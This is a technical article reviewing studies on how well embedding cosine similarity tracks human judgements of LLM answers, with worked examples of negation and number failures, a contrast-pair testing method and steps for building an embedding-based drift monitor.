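Of the 66 pairs the 12 models form, the cosine score put four in the wrong order, BERTScore five and ROUGE-L seven. The cosine score's advantage over BERTScore in rank correlation comes from one pair, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003. The Pearson correlations are also inconclusive. With only 12 models, the 95% intervals overlap, running from about 0.89 to 0.99 around the cosine score's 0.970 and from about 0.81 to 0.98 around BERTScore's 0.944.

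Most of the 66 comparisons were also easy, because the models ranged from untuned GPT-3 to GPT-4. Among the four models that people rated highest, the cosine score reversed two of the six pairs (τ = 0.33), placing GPT-3.5 fourth when people had placed it second. Teams today are more likely to choose between two strong models than between a strong one and an untuned one, and the study provides little evidence on how well the score works for that choice.

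The technical set-up affected agreement with human raters as much as the choice of metric did. When Aynetdinov and Akbik replaced their encoder with DeBERTa, the network behind their BERTScore results, averaging the token vectors gave a τ of 0.870, while using only the vector of a special token that represents the whole text gave 0.756. That gap is larger than the one between the cosine score and ROUGE-L.

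The Hugging Face tutorial on SemScore tested the method on data from the LMSYS arena, a site where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and where the votes determine each model's rating. The tutorial used the conversations in which one of the models was GPT-4 and averaged the cosine similarity between the other model's answers and GPT-4's. Vicuna-13B, an open model, averaged 0.770. Ranking the models by their averages gave an order close to the arena's. The tutorial calls the correlation "good but not perfect" and supports this with charts rather than a coefficient. WizardLM-13B and FastChat-T5-3B ranked higher than in the arena, and PaLM 2 ranked lower.

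Using GPT-4 as the reference explains part of that match, since models that resemble a strong model tend to win votes. But a model better than GPT-4 would score lower if its answers were different, while training a model on GPT-4's answers would raise its score by making it sound similar. Arena users also write their own questions, so each model's average came from a different set of questions. Some questions allow only one sensible answer, and a model that happened to receive many of those would score well for that reason alone.

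### Experts who pick the odd one out

Rankings like these depend on people grading each answer, which they often do inconsistently. Skopek and colleagues found that raters using their 1-to-5 scale agreed much more on answers to the same instruction than across all 900 answers. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.32 when they computed it separately for each instruction's three answers, compared with 0.11 for the full set. They suggest asking raters to rank two answers rather than grade each one.

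In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) built a test of similarity measures from experts' relative judgements. An expert reads three short texts about the same source and picks the one whose ideas differ most from the other two. One set of texts consisted of notes by 11 teachers, ChatGPT and Claude on what pupils had understood in four maths lessons. The other consisted of feedback by 32 teachers and four language models on 18 pupils' essays. Ten maths educators made 640 odd-one-out choices, and seven English teachers made 458. They were told to judge the ideas and ignore tone, style and length.

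An encoder can't pick the odd one out directly, so the researchers converted its cosines into probabilities. With *s* for the cosine between two texts, their formula reduces to

$$P(A\text{ is the odd one out})=\frac{s_{BC}}{s_{AB}+s_{AC}+s_{BC}}$$

In words, A is likely to be the odd one out if B and C are close to each other. They then measured how far these probabilities *p* were from the shares of experts *q* who chose each text, using the Hellinger distance:

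$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}}$$

The table gives average distances, where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap, so lower numbers mean better agreement. Post-processing here means removing the directions that most of the embeddings share, which spreads out the cosines. Nam and colleagues tried one such method on the maths notes and two on the essay feedback, and the table shows the more successful of those two.

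| Method | Maths notes | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all three texts | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| 16 encoders, original cosines | 0.650 to 0.653 | 0.481 to 0.490 |
| 16 encoders after post-processing | 0.665 to 0.699 | 0.415 to 0.480 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| BERTopic, a topic model | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1, scoring each pair for similarity | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1, picking the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

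All 16 encoders did about as well as guessing on their original cosines, but the conversion to probabilities would make almost any encoder score that way. Suppose the cosines are 0.90 for A and B, 0.84 for A and C, and 0.82 for B and C. Text C is the odd one out, but the formula gives it a probability of only 0.35, compared with 0.33 for B and 0.32 for A. If every expert chose C, the distance would be 0.638, only slightly better than the 0.650 for guessing. An encoder with cosines in such a narrow range could pick the same text as the experts every time and still score close to guessing. A fairer measure would be the share of triplets in which the encoder's least similar text was the one the experts chose.

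The post-processed results are more informative because their cosines are more spread out. On the essay feedback, the better post-processing method brought every encoder's distance below that of guessing, so the embeddings contained some of what the teachers were looking for. On the maths notes, post-processing made every encoder worse than guessing, though wider gaps between the cosines should have helped if the encoders had been finding the right texts. The maths notes therefore show no sign of agreement, but this isn't conclusive because post-processing can push cosines near or below zero, where the formula can give unreliable results.

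Nam and colleagues report that the LLM judge improved on the other methods by 11% for the maths notes and 18% for the essay feedback. Much of that lead came from asking the judge the same question the experts had answered, which an encoder can't answer directly. When GPT-4.1 instead had to score the similarity of each pair, and its scores were converted in the same way as the cosines, its distance on the essay feedback was 0.452, slightly worse than BLEU and worse than nine of the 16 post-processed encoders. Being able to answer the experts' question is a practical advantage of a judge, but it means that the comparison doesn't isolate how well each method recognises similar ideas.

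The judge was also far from matching the experts. On maths triplets that experts found easy, GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority choice about 70% of the time. On the hard ones, the paper's main text gives 44% and its appendix 35%, compared with 33% for guessing. It's unclear how much better another expert would have done. On the maths notes, the distance for guessing is 0.650 with no spread, and the formula gives that value when all the votes in every triplet go to one text. Probably a single expert judged each triplet, in which case the data can't show how often two experts agree.

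The encoders' similarity scores for the maths notes correlated moderately to highly with one another, but not significantly with either version of the LLM judge. Getting the same result from a second encoder is therefore weak evidence that the result is right.

### One reference and 47 raters

The largest set of ratings comes from *Response drift across frontier large language models*. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 47 volunteers each put 62 questions to ten AI systems through their public web pages, including some running on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each volunteer then rated their 620 answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to an expert's reference answer, giving 29,140 ratings in total. The researchers averaged the 47 ratings for each combination of model and question and converted them to a deviation, where a rating of 5 becomes 0 and a rating of 1 becomes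 1. They compared the 620 averages with automated measures of similarity to the same references.

Embedding similarity correlated with deviation at 0.128, and a composite of all the automated features correlated at 0.134, which the paper rounds to 0.13. Surprisingly, the positive correlation means that answers closer to the reference received slightly worse ratings. Each measure accounted for less than 2% of the variation in deviation.

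The researchers then tried to predict deviation from seven automated features together, including word overlap and length as well as embedding similarity. They trained each regression on part of the data and tested it on the rest, using

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared error of the regression}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the mean}}$$

An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means that the regression did worse than predicting the mean every time. Linear regression scored −0.07, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) −0.02, and the weakest neural network −0.54. The features were no better at identifying which group of models an answer came from. Eight of the ten systems formed a low-rated group, so always answering "low-rated" would be right 80% of the time, and the classifiers were right 79% to 82% of the time. The one exception was a random forest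 trained on the other five kinds of question, which reached an *R*² of 0.26 on safety questions, possibly because refusals and hedges are easy to recognise.

Random error in the ratings can't explain such weak results. The study reports an agreement of 0.84 for single ratings, and averaging 47 such ratings would remove nearly all the random error.

The correlation is less certain. The supplement's text gives semantic similarity the strongest correlation, at 0.31, but the accompanying table lists 0.128 for semantic similarity and a maximum of 0.221 for another measure. A separate regression on semantic similarity alone has an *R*² of 0.029, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.17 in absolute size. The sign is also in doubt. A positive correlation would mean that answers closer to the references were rated worse, but another analysis found that the two best-rated models gave closer answers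 on average and that, for models in the same group, greater similarity went with *lower* deviation. Those two findings are incompatible with a positive correlation. Together with the regression, they suggest a value of about −0.17, meaning that closer answers received slightly better ratings. The relationship is weak on any of these figures, since even 0.31 would account for only about 10% of the variation, but the claim that similarity went with worse ratings may be wrong.

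If the positive sign is right, the mix of questions could have produced it. The next table shows the study's composite similarity averaged over the ten models, with the deviations converted back to ratings.

| Type of question | Average similarity to the reference | Average human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics | 0.62 | 2.25 |
| Conversation | 0.65 | 2.13 |
| Reasoning | 0.69 | 2.14 |
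| Coding | 0.70 | 2.02 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 2.13 |
| Specialist knowledge | 0.71 | 1.82 |

Answers to safety questions were the least similar to their references but received the best ratings, while answers to specialist questions were the most similar and received the worst. Across these six averages, similarity and rating correlate at −0.70. Specialist questions may force every answer to use the same technical terms, which raises similarity, while raters penalise wrong details heavily. Similarity could still help to pick the better of two answers to the same question. Testing this would require correlations within each question, but the published tables break similarity down only by model and by type of question.

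The correlation between model averages is just as fragile. Across all ten systems, embedding similarity correlates with rating at 0.52, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.87. Claude and Gemini had both the best ratings and the highest similarity, and without them the correlation is −0.77. The study found no statistically significant difference between the other eight, so this reversal is probably mostly noise.

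The study emphasizes a "28-fold" compression of the gap between Claude and ChatGPT, which differ by 33.5 percentage points in human-rated deviation but only 1.2 points in composite similarity. That figure treats the two scales as if they were the same. The ten systems' average similarities run only from 0.653 to 0.708, so 1.2 points is about a fifth of the range. The deviation gap covers its whole range, so the compression relative to range is about fivefold. The paper also doesn't name the encoder it used for embedding similarity, although the range of cosine scores depends on the encoder.

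Eight of the ten systems received average human ratings between 1.8 and 1.9, on a scale where 2 means that major errors or omissions dominate the answer and 1 means that the answer is irrelevant or incorrect or refuses the question. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, averaged about 1.8 even on mathematics. Such low ratings are hard to believe as a measure of correctness, and the researchers don't claim that they are one. They acknowledge that each question had only one reference, so a correct answer with a different structure or emphasis could have scored badly. This weakens any conclusion about the quality of the models, but it matters less for the comparison with embeddings, since the encoder and the raters compared each answer with the same text.

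Blinding is a more serious concern, because the volunteers had pasted the questions into each company's web page themselves and could have seen which model wrote which answer. The researchers removed the names and shuffled the order before the rating began, but people may still have recognised some answers. The raters also agreed closely, even though each had collected a separate set of answers. Their alpha was 0.79, compared with 0.11 on the 1-to-5 scale in Skopek and colleagues' study, where several people rated the *same* answer. Training before the rating may explain this agreement, as may shared opinions about the models. If opinions about a brand influenced the ratings, no measure computed from the text could have predicted that influence.

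The researchers offer to share the ratings, references and similarity scores on request, and plan to publish them when the paper appears in a journal. Until outsiders can recompute the result, the study is stronger evidence that the correlation was weak in one large sample than that it was negative.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from what varied in each sample. Suppose a human rating is the sum of two unrelated parts: whether the answer addresses the task at all (*T*), and whether its details are right (*D*). Suppose also that cosine similarity follows the first part perfectly and the second not at all. Its correlation with the rating would then be

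$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(D)}}$$

With the same encoder and the same kind of judgement, the correlation is 0.89 if *T* varies four times as much as *D*, but 0.30 if *T* varies only a tenth as much. Aynetdinov and Akbik's sample was probably closer to the first case, because it included models that weren't trained to follow instructions. The expert triplets in *IDEAlign* were close to the second, because all three texts discussed the same lesson or essay and differed mainly in interpretation. A score can therefore be good at detecting answers that miss the point even if it is poor at comparing answers that address it.

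Averaging widens the gap further, because the 0.970 was calculated from 12 averages over 252 answers each, while the 0.13 was calculated from averages for individual questions. A single figure, such as the 0.82 reported for a drift measure called the Intent Drift Score, means little unless the reader knows what was averaged and how different the texts were.

Raters in these studies also judged different things. When experts grade overall quality, they can mark an answer down for being clumsy or badly organised, and an encoder may pick up some of that. Nam and colleagues told their experts to disregard style, but nobody can give an encoder that instruction. To test the effect of style, they took the two maths notes with the lowest average similarity and rewrote them more formally. Similarity rose by between 17% and 82% across five encoders, while the scores from two LLM judges changed by 5%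 or less. The test was tiny, and the rewriting slightly changed the meaning of one note, from pupils thinking they would have to add instead of multiply to pupils discussing *whether* to add. Still, the large changes in similarity are consistent with the encoders' poor results on the maths notes, which some teachers wrote in fragments and others in full sentences.

A team can change the number of references. Skopek and colleagues used two for each instruction, one from GPT-4 and one from a large version of Google's PaLM 2. They kept the higher score, so an answer needed to resemble only one acceptable text. The same approach would work with cosines, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* recommends that future raters compare answers with several references. More references don't guarantee a better result, though. In Skopek and colleagues' tests, LLM judges that saw no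 reference did about as well as the metrics that used them.

Even a perfect measure of similarity to the reference may miss what staff care about. Bach and colleagues also used interviews and a survey to ask the experts at DNV's help desk how useful they found the machine-written drafts. The researchers point out that a draft can be a useful starting point even when the final reply is very different. A draft can also score high without being useful. The model wrote each draft from the three most similar past cases, and DNV's replies share a lot of standard wording, such as an opening line that thanks the customer for contacting the service. That wording raises the cosine similarity whether or not the technical advice is good. To find out whether similarity predicts usefulness, the experts would have to rate individual drafts before editing them, including some they later discard.

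## Where similar wording hides different behaviour

Stock phrases like those in DNV's replies are a mild case. A response can match the reference almost entirely and still give the customer the wrong answer because one detail differs. Two equally good answers can also have little wording in common. A similarity score can therefore pass a bad response and fail a good one, and no single threshold reliably prevents both.

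### Close texts, different behaviour

Suppose an online shop has approved the answer "You can return the headphones within 30 days if you have the receipt." Each of these responses stays close to that wording but gives the customer something different.

| What changed | Response |
|---|---|
| A negation | You can't return the headphones within 30 days if you have the receipt. |
| A number | You can return the headphones within 90 days if you have the receipt. |
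| A name | You can return the speakers within 30 days if you have the receipt. |
| A dropped condition | You can return the headphones within 30 days. |
| A refusal that repeats the request | I'm sorry, but I can't advise you on returning the headphones within 30 days with a receipt. |
| A polite opening without an answer | Of course, I'd be happy to help you return the headphones! Return periods and receipt rules vary, so please check our website. |

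Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how eight recent general-purpose encoders and two older ones handle negation. The test took pairs of STS Benchmark sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent and added a negated copy of one sentence from each pair. An encoder passed if that sentence had a higher cosine with its paraphrase than with its negated copy. The recent encoders passed 77% of the time on average and all-mpnet-base-v2 passed 71%, where guessing would give 50%. For example, bge-base-en-v1.5 gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine of 0.88 with a paraphrase and 0.96 with its negation. On a harder set that mixes negation with antonyms and offers three candidates, the recent encoders averaged 59% and all-mpnet-base-v2 got 31%, where guessing would give 33%.

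Encoders have even more trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answer with a 20% stake should be closer to the question than the answer with a 5% stake. Across all number formats, the encoders picked the right answer 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Average accuracy was 62% for numbers such as 0.8 and 50% for four-digit whole numbers. This task is harder than a fidelity check because it requires comparing the sizes of two numbers, whereas a score that compares a response with its reference needs only to fall when 20% becomes 5%.

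Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, ran a closer test of that situation on longer texts. A language model wrote two versions of each of 8,327 passages from encyclopedia articles, research abstracts, short stories and logic questions. One version was a near-copy with a single altered fact or logical relation, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. The other was a free rewrite, with instructions to keep every fact. A small encoder called F2LLM-v2-80M gave the altered copy a higher cosine with the original in 99.6% of cases, with averages of 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the rewrites. Nobody checked the rewrites by hand, so some may contain errors, but occasional errors couldn't explain a result this close to 100%.

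Cao's encoders gave the paraphrase a higher similarity score than the altered copy 77% of the time, and Adeola's did so 0.4% of the time, probably largely because the texts were so different. Cao used single sentences, in which one "not" is a sizeable share of the words. Adeola's passages averaged 116 words and the rewrites 574. The rewrite's cosine averaged 0.12 lower than the altered copy's when the rewrite was less than 3.6 times as long as the original, and 0.22 lower when it was at least 6.7 times as long. A team therefore can't infer much about its own responses from a published failure rate unless they are similar in length to the texts tested and vary as much in wording.

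Detection also depends on where the wrong answers come from. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested methods that flag an answer as unsupported when it is too far from its source document. Sinha set each threshold to catch about 95% of the wrong answers, then counted how many correct answers were flagged too. When the wrong answers were taken from other questions, a score that combined embedding similarity with two other measures flagged no correct answers. When ChatGPT had written the wrong answers, embedding similarity flagged every correct one. Even at a stricter threshold, which caught only 67% of the wrong answers, it flagged about 78% of the correct ones, whereas flagging 67% of all answers at random would flag about 67% of them. ChatGPT's wrong answers were harder to catch because they stayed on the subject, while answers taken from other questions are usually about something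 else.

A refusal that repeats the request should cause the same problem, since it takes most of its words from the question, as a helpful answer often does. This is an inference, because Cao, Deng and colleagues, Adeola and Sinha all tested facts, numbers or logic, not refusals. A curt "I can't help with that" shares no topic words with the approved answer and would probably score low. A team that tests its monitor on curt refusals could therefore overestimate how well it will catch ones that repeat the request. Partial compliance may be even harder to detect, because the polite response in the table contains nothing false. It only omits the return period and the condition, which might lower BERTScore's recall.

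### Different texts, equally good behaviour

A user asks two assistants how to cut a heating bill. One recommends turning the thermostat down at night and bleeding the radiators. The other recommends insulating the loft and sealing the gaps around the windows. Both answers are useful, but they share no advice, so using either as the reference will make the other look worse. Differences in format and length have a similar effect, even though a numbered list and a paragraph can give the same instructions and a one-line answer can be as correct as a full page.

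Wording varies a lot even when the model hasn't changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* describes an experiment in which each prompt was sent 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting for the randomness of word choice, about 99% of the outputs were distinct. The average overlap between two answers, meaning the words they shared as a fraction of all the words in either, was 0.52 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.47 for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0, slightly rewording the prompt cut gpt-4o-mini's overlap from 0.89 to 0.63. The experiment measured only words, so it doesn't show that all the answers were equally good.

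Embeddings are less sensitive to rewording than word counts are, but rewording still affects them. Adeola tested the same small encoder on texts that other researchers had rewritten in several styles. Versions with the same content had an average cosine of 0.79, well below the 0.99 for passages with an altered fact.

An accurate summary can have a lower cosine similarity to its source article than an inaccurate one. In a set of 1,600 news summaries that experts rated for consistency with the original article, one about Leicester City football club scored 5 out of 5 but had a cosine of 0.54 with its article. Another garbled the footballer Filipe Luis's position on a move to Atlético Madrid and scored 2, but had a cosine of 0.87. Adeola chose these examples because two encoders disagreed about them, so they aren't typical. Across all 1,600 summaries, though, the rank correlation between cosine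 and consistency was only 0.21.

### Why the topic outweighs the decisive detail

Encoders learn from pairs of texts that should be close, such as a question and its answer, and pairs that should be far apart. The far pairs are often random texts on other subjects, which an encoder can separate by topic alone. People also give some credit for a shared topic when they rate similarity. On the STS scale as Cao describes it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, two texts that say different things about one topic get 0.2, and two that are roughly equivalent but differ in important information get 0.6. A high cosine between a correct answer and one with the wrong date is therefore partly in line with such ratings.

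Averaging the token vectors dilutes any signal from the decisive word. If a text has four tokens with the vector (1, 0) and a decisive one with (0, 1), the average is (0.8, 0.2). Flipping the decisive token to (0, −1) changes the average to (0.8, −0.2), and the cosine between the two averages is 0.60/0.68 = 0.88. With 99 ordinary tokens instead of four, the cosine after the same flip is 0.9998. The effect is weaker in real encoders, because a "not" also changes the vectors of the words around it.

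Pooling can't be the whole explanation, however. Adeola picked an encoder that uses only the last token's vector because averaging might dilute a small change, and it still failed 99.6% of the time.

Surrounding text also makes embeddings less sensitive to a number. Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 versions of one sentence about a shareholder, with holdings from 1 to 1,000, and compared neighbouring versions using Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large encoder. The cosine similarities clustered near 1, much more tightly than when the encoder received only the numbers. Most encoders also did better when the researchers shortened "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" to "Which number is above 200?". In a very long text, the pipeline may also cut the text off before the decisive detail.

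The embedding may still contain the missing detail. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained small models to read numbers back out of older word embeddings and recovered magnitudes accurately up to 1,000. Deng and colleagues tried something similar with modern encoders, but they report adjusted *R*² values from 1.01 to 4.98, and a valid adjusted *R*² can't exceed 1. The formula breaks down when an embedding has more dimensions than there are test answers. Undoing the adjustment for a test set of 300 answers gives an ordinary *R*² of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for the six encoders with the most dimensions, and a value below zero for the small encoder MiniLM. Some of the accuracy may come from topics that have typical values, such as share prices. Even so, a regression could recover much of the number from embeddings whose cosines barely reflected it. Cosine similarity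 adds up every dimension by a fixed rule, so the few that track a number or a negation have little influence on the total.

### Steck and colleagues' case against cosine similarity

Steck and colleagues make a more basic objection, which is that the cosine between two learned embeddings may be arbitrary. Their proof concerns recommender systems. A table *X* records which users chose which items, and a model learns two matrices, *A* and *B*, that give every user and every item an embedding. To predict a user's interest in an item, the model multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds the products (the dot product). One common way to train it is to minimise

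$$\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\,\|AB^\top\|^2$$

where the double bars mean the sum of all squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large values. *A* and *B* appear only as a product. Anyone can therefore multiply one dimension of every item embedding by 3, divide the same dimension of every user embedding by 3, and leave both the predictions and the training objective unchanged.

Rescaling the embeddings can change the cosines without changing the predictions. For example, if two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has (6, 3), the user's predicted interest is 9 for the first item and 3 for the second, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the items' first coordinate by three and dividing the user's by three gives items (3, 1) and (3, −1) and user (2, 3). The predictions are still 9 and 3, but the cosine is now 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate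 instead makes it −0.8. Nothing in the training data favours one of these values over the others. Steck and colleagues work out an extreme case, with as many dimensions as items, in which one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model produced very different patterns of similarity.

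The proof depends on that penalty. If training penalises the user and item embeddings separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines measure meaning well. They expect the problem to extend to deep networks but don't prove that it does.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the freedom to stretch the embeddings disappears when training uses vectors of length 1, as it does for most modern text encoders. A stretch would then change the training loss, so it would no longer be arbitrary. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 *after* training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch is already in them. Steck and colleagues had already suggested training on cosine similarity as a remedy. Bouhsine wrongly claims that stretching both item embeddings in the same way preserves their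 dot product, which in the example above goes from 0 to 8. This change is another reason why the proof doesn't transfer directly to text encoders, which usually process both texts with the same network and so have no second matrix to cancel a stretch.

The warning has more force for vectors from a language model that nobody trained for similarity, such as the DeBERTa vectors in Liu and Shu's study. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of an encoder's geometry to tell whether its cosines are reliable. (Anisotropy is the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone.)

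Removing the arbitrariness that Steck and colleagues identified doesn't make cosine similarity sensitive to the right things. Adeola later trained the small encoder on examples of this exact error, with cosine similarity in the training objective, as Bouhsine recommends. The trained encoder still scored the altered copy above the faithful rewrite in 71% of cases. For a modern text encoder, what the training pairs rewarded is a bigger concern than that arbitrariness.

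### A contrast-pair test for one's own policy

A team can measure the problem on its own responses in an afternoon or two, using approved answers and the policy behind them.

1. Choose approved answers that cover the policy, and mark the details in each that the policy makes decisive: a time limit, a condition, a prohibition, a product name.
2. Copy each answer and change one decisive detail. Leave everything else alone. Make a separate copy for each kind of violation.
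3. Write a free paraphrase of each approved answer that keeps every decisive detail, with the variety of wording and length that the deployed model produces.
4. Ask two people who haven't seen the scores to confirm that every altered copy breaks the policy and every paraphrase follows it.
5. Compute the cosine of each version with the approved answer, and count how often the violation is closer than the paraphrase.

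In the shop's case, the violation might say 90 days instead of 30. The paraphrase might be "As long as you've kept the receipt, we'll take the headphones back for up to 30 days." Suppose the violation has a cosine of 0.97 with the approved answer and the paraphrase has 0.84. A threshold of 0.90 would then pass the violation and block the paraphrase. Any threshold low enough to pass the paraphrase would also pass the violation, and Tacheny's calibration can't fix this because it never changes the order of two scores.

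Here are invented results for 30 approved answers, each with one paraphrase and four violations.

| Violation | Comparisons | Violation closer than paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 30 | 21 |
| Number or name changed | 30 | 27 |
| Condition dropped | 30 | 24 |
| Refusal that repeats the request | 30 | 12 |
| All | 120 | 84 (70%) |

The score ranked 84 of the 120 comparisons the wrong way round, or 70%, whereas ranking at random would get about 50% wrong. Each reversed comparison causes at least one mistake at any threshold, so with two decisions per comparison, the error rate can't fall below 84/240, or 35%. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval around 70% would run from about 61% to 77%. But four comparisons depend on each paraphrase, so resampling whole answers would give a more reliable interval.

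How often the altered copy scores higher than the rewrite matters more than the average difference. After Adeola's training, the rewrites had a higher average cosine than the altered copies, 0.982 against 0.950, even though the altered copy still scored higher in 71% of cases. A minority of large differences in the right direction outweighed many small ones in the wrong direction. A harmless edit of the same size, such as "thirty days" for "30 days", is also a useful control. If it lowers the cosine as much as "90 days" does, the drop reflects the edit rather than the violation.

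*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) automated the alterations. It converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, and turns it back into text. The edits add a negation, swap two roles, delete a detail, insert an antonym or replace a word with a more general one. Two people checked 200 of the results and found that at least 98% differed in meaning from the original. They also judged 34% to 45% less fluent, which could lower the cosine for reasons unrelated to meaning. The researchers kept only sentences that another model confidently labelled as contradictions. That filter suits a general benchmark but not a policy test, because dropping a condition often doesn't produce a contradiction. Deleted details made up less than 10% of the final set.

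*ALEE* (2026) extends the method across languages by comparing a translation with the original English sentence and with an altered version of it. A shop whose assistant answers in several languages could use the same design to test whether a correct French reply is closer to its approved English answer than to an English violation.

### What re-weighting, fine-tuning and entailment models change

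Cao's remedy leaves the encoder alone and changes how much each dimension counts. Given examples of a text, its paraphrase and its negation, the method calculates how much more dimension *k* contributes to the cosine with the paraphrase than to the cosine with the negation. With *v*ₖ as the average of that difference, scaled so that the largest is 1, the weight is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{a v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a v_i}}$$

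where the constant *a* controls how strongly the weights favour the useful dimensions. On the test with negations and antonyms, weights learned from 200 examples raised the eight recent encoders from 59% to 74% on average. Using 1,000 examples gave 75%, so more data of the same kind adds little. Weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy on this harder test by only 2.4 points. They also lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings slightly, from 0.866 to 0.857. A team would therefore need examples of each kind of violation it cares about, and Cao's results cover only negation and antonyms.

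Adeola fine-tuned an encoder on 66,610 sets of a passage, a faithful rewrite and an altered copy, which raised the share of correct rankings from 0.4% to 29%. Average similarity between differently styled versions of the same content rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But the encoder had learned to penalise missing facts, so its cosines fell for texts that were accurate but incomplete. The score for a fully consistent summary about Chelsea's interest in the footballer Yoshinori Muto fell from 0.91 to 0.45. Across the 1,600 news summaries, the correlation with expert ratings of consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. Shared names could also hide false claims. The score for a summary that mixed real Liverpool players with invented statements rose from 0.41 to 0.89. These results come from one small encoder, and a larger one might do better.

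An entailment model processes two texts together and estimates whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Because the order of the texts matters, it can detect an omission that a cosine can't. "You can return the headphones within 30 days" implies the approved answer, but the approved answer, which also requires a receipt, doesn't imply the shorter one.

The results vary widely with the model. Sinha found that, on ChatGPT's wrong answers, one entailment model flagged every correct answer when set to catch 94% of the errors. A combination of two models caught 93% of the errors and flagged 57% of the correct answers (95% interval, 46% to 68%). GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, flagged only 7% of the correct answers but missed a third of the errors.

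Another obstacle is the amount of computation. An entailment model needs a separate run for each direction of every pair of texts, so comparing 20 responses with one another takes 380 runs, while an encoder needs 20. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) therefore uses embeddings instead of entailment to detect invented content by comparing several responses. The paper presents symmetry as an advantage, but a symmetric score loses the directional information that reveals a dropped condition.

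Checking for entailment doesn't solve the problem of valid but different answers either. The two pieces of heating advice neither imply nor contradict each other, so a good model would label the pair neutral, the same label it would give an unrelated answer. Adding reference answers helps only if they include the advice the assistant gives. To accept both answers, a team has to check each against the customer's question and the policy's requirements. A short program may be enough to check rules about format.

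## How to build a drift monitor from embeddings

Detecting drift is in one way easier than grading answers, because a team only needs to know whether a model's answers have changed since they were last acceptable, not which of two answers is better. But a monitor based on cosine similarity can still miss a small but important change, such as a return period of 90 days instead of 30.

Building a basic monitor takes eight steps:

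1. Fix a set of prompts that covers the behaviour that matters, and keep the system prompt, the model settings and the encoder the same.
2. Send each prompt several times, because a single answer doesn't show how much the model varies.
3. Check the answers and store them as the baseline, as text as well as embeddings.
4. Run a null test by collecting more answers from the same unchanged model and comparing them with the baseline.
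5. Choose a statistic that reduces the comparison of two batches to one number.
6. Set a threshold that the statistic rarely crosses in null tests.
7. Repeat the run on a schedule.
8. When the alarm fires, read the answers that changed most.

*PRISM* (2026), a system for testing the prompts of business chatbots, re-runs its whole test suite against the deployed prompt every day to find tests that used to pass and now fail. A daily schedule also suits an embedding monitor.

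The encoder must stay fixed because a new one would change the embeddings even if the answers stayed the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety classifiers, which can fail when the model that supplies their embeddings changes. A team that stores its baseline as text can embed it again if it has to switch encoders.

### Why live traffic confuses users with the model

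Comparing customer conversations from two periods needs no test prompts, but it mixes changes in the model with changes in what customers ask. Suppose every answer about returns has the embedding (1, 0) and every answer about delivery has (0, 1). In November, 80% of questions are about returns and 20% are about delivery, so the average embedding is (0.8, 0.2). In December, the split is even, so the average is (0.5, 0.5). The cosine similarity between the two averages is 0.86 rather than 1, even though the model answers every question exactly as before.

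*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a drift monitor that sorts baseline embeddings into clusters, assigns each new text to the nearest cluster, and measures how much the clusters' shares of the texts have changed. The researchers tested it on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews, for instance by raising or lowering the share of posts on certain subjects. Sensitivity improved little beyond six to ten clusters. The method can reveal a new topic in customer chats, but the tests covered only changes in human writing, not in a model's behaviour.

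The right fix for a decline depends on its cause. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) simulates a decline in a question-answering model by sending it harder questions from step 200 onwards. A team would want to know about such a decline, but restoring an earlier version of the model wouldn't fix it.

With fixed prompts, changes in what users ask can't affect the comparison, but drift can still have other causes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the retrieval system, the tools, the feedback loop with users and the refusal policy as possible sources. A team should therefore log the version of each component with every run.

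Fixed prompts also miss problems on subjects that nobody thought to include. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh one. If the old version of the model is still available, the team can send recent customer questions to both versions, so that the questions are realistic and the same for both batches.

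### How much an unchanged model varies

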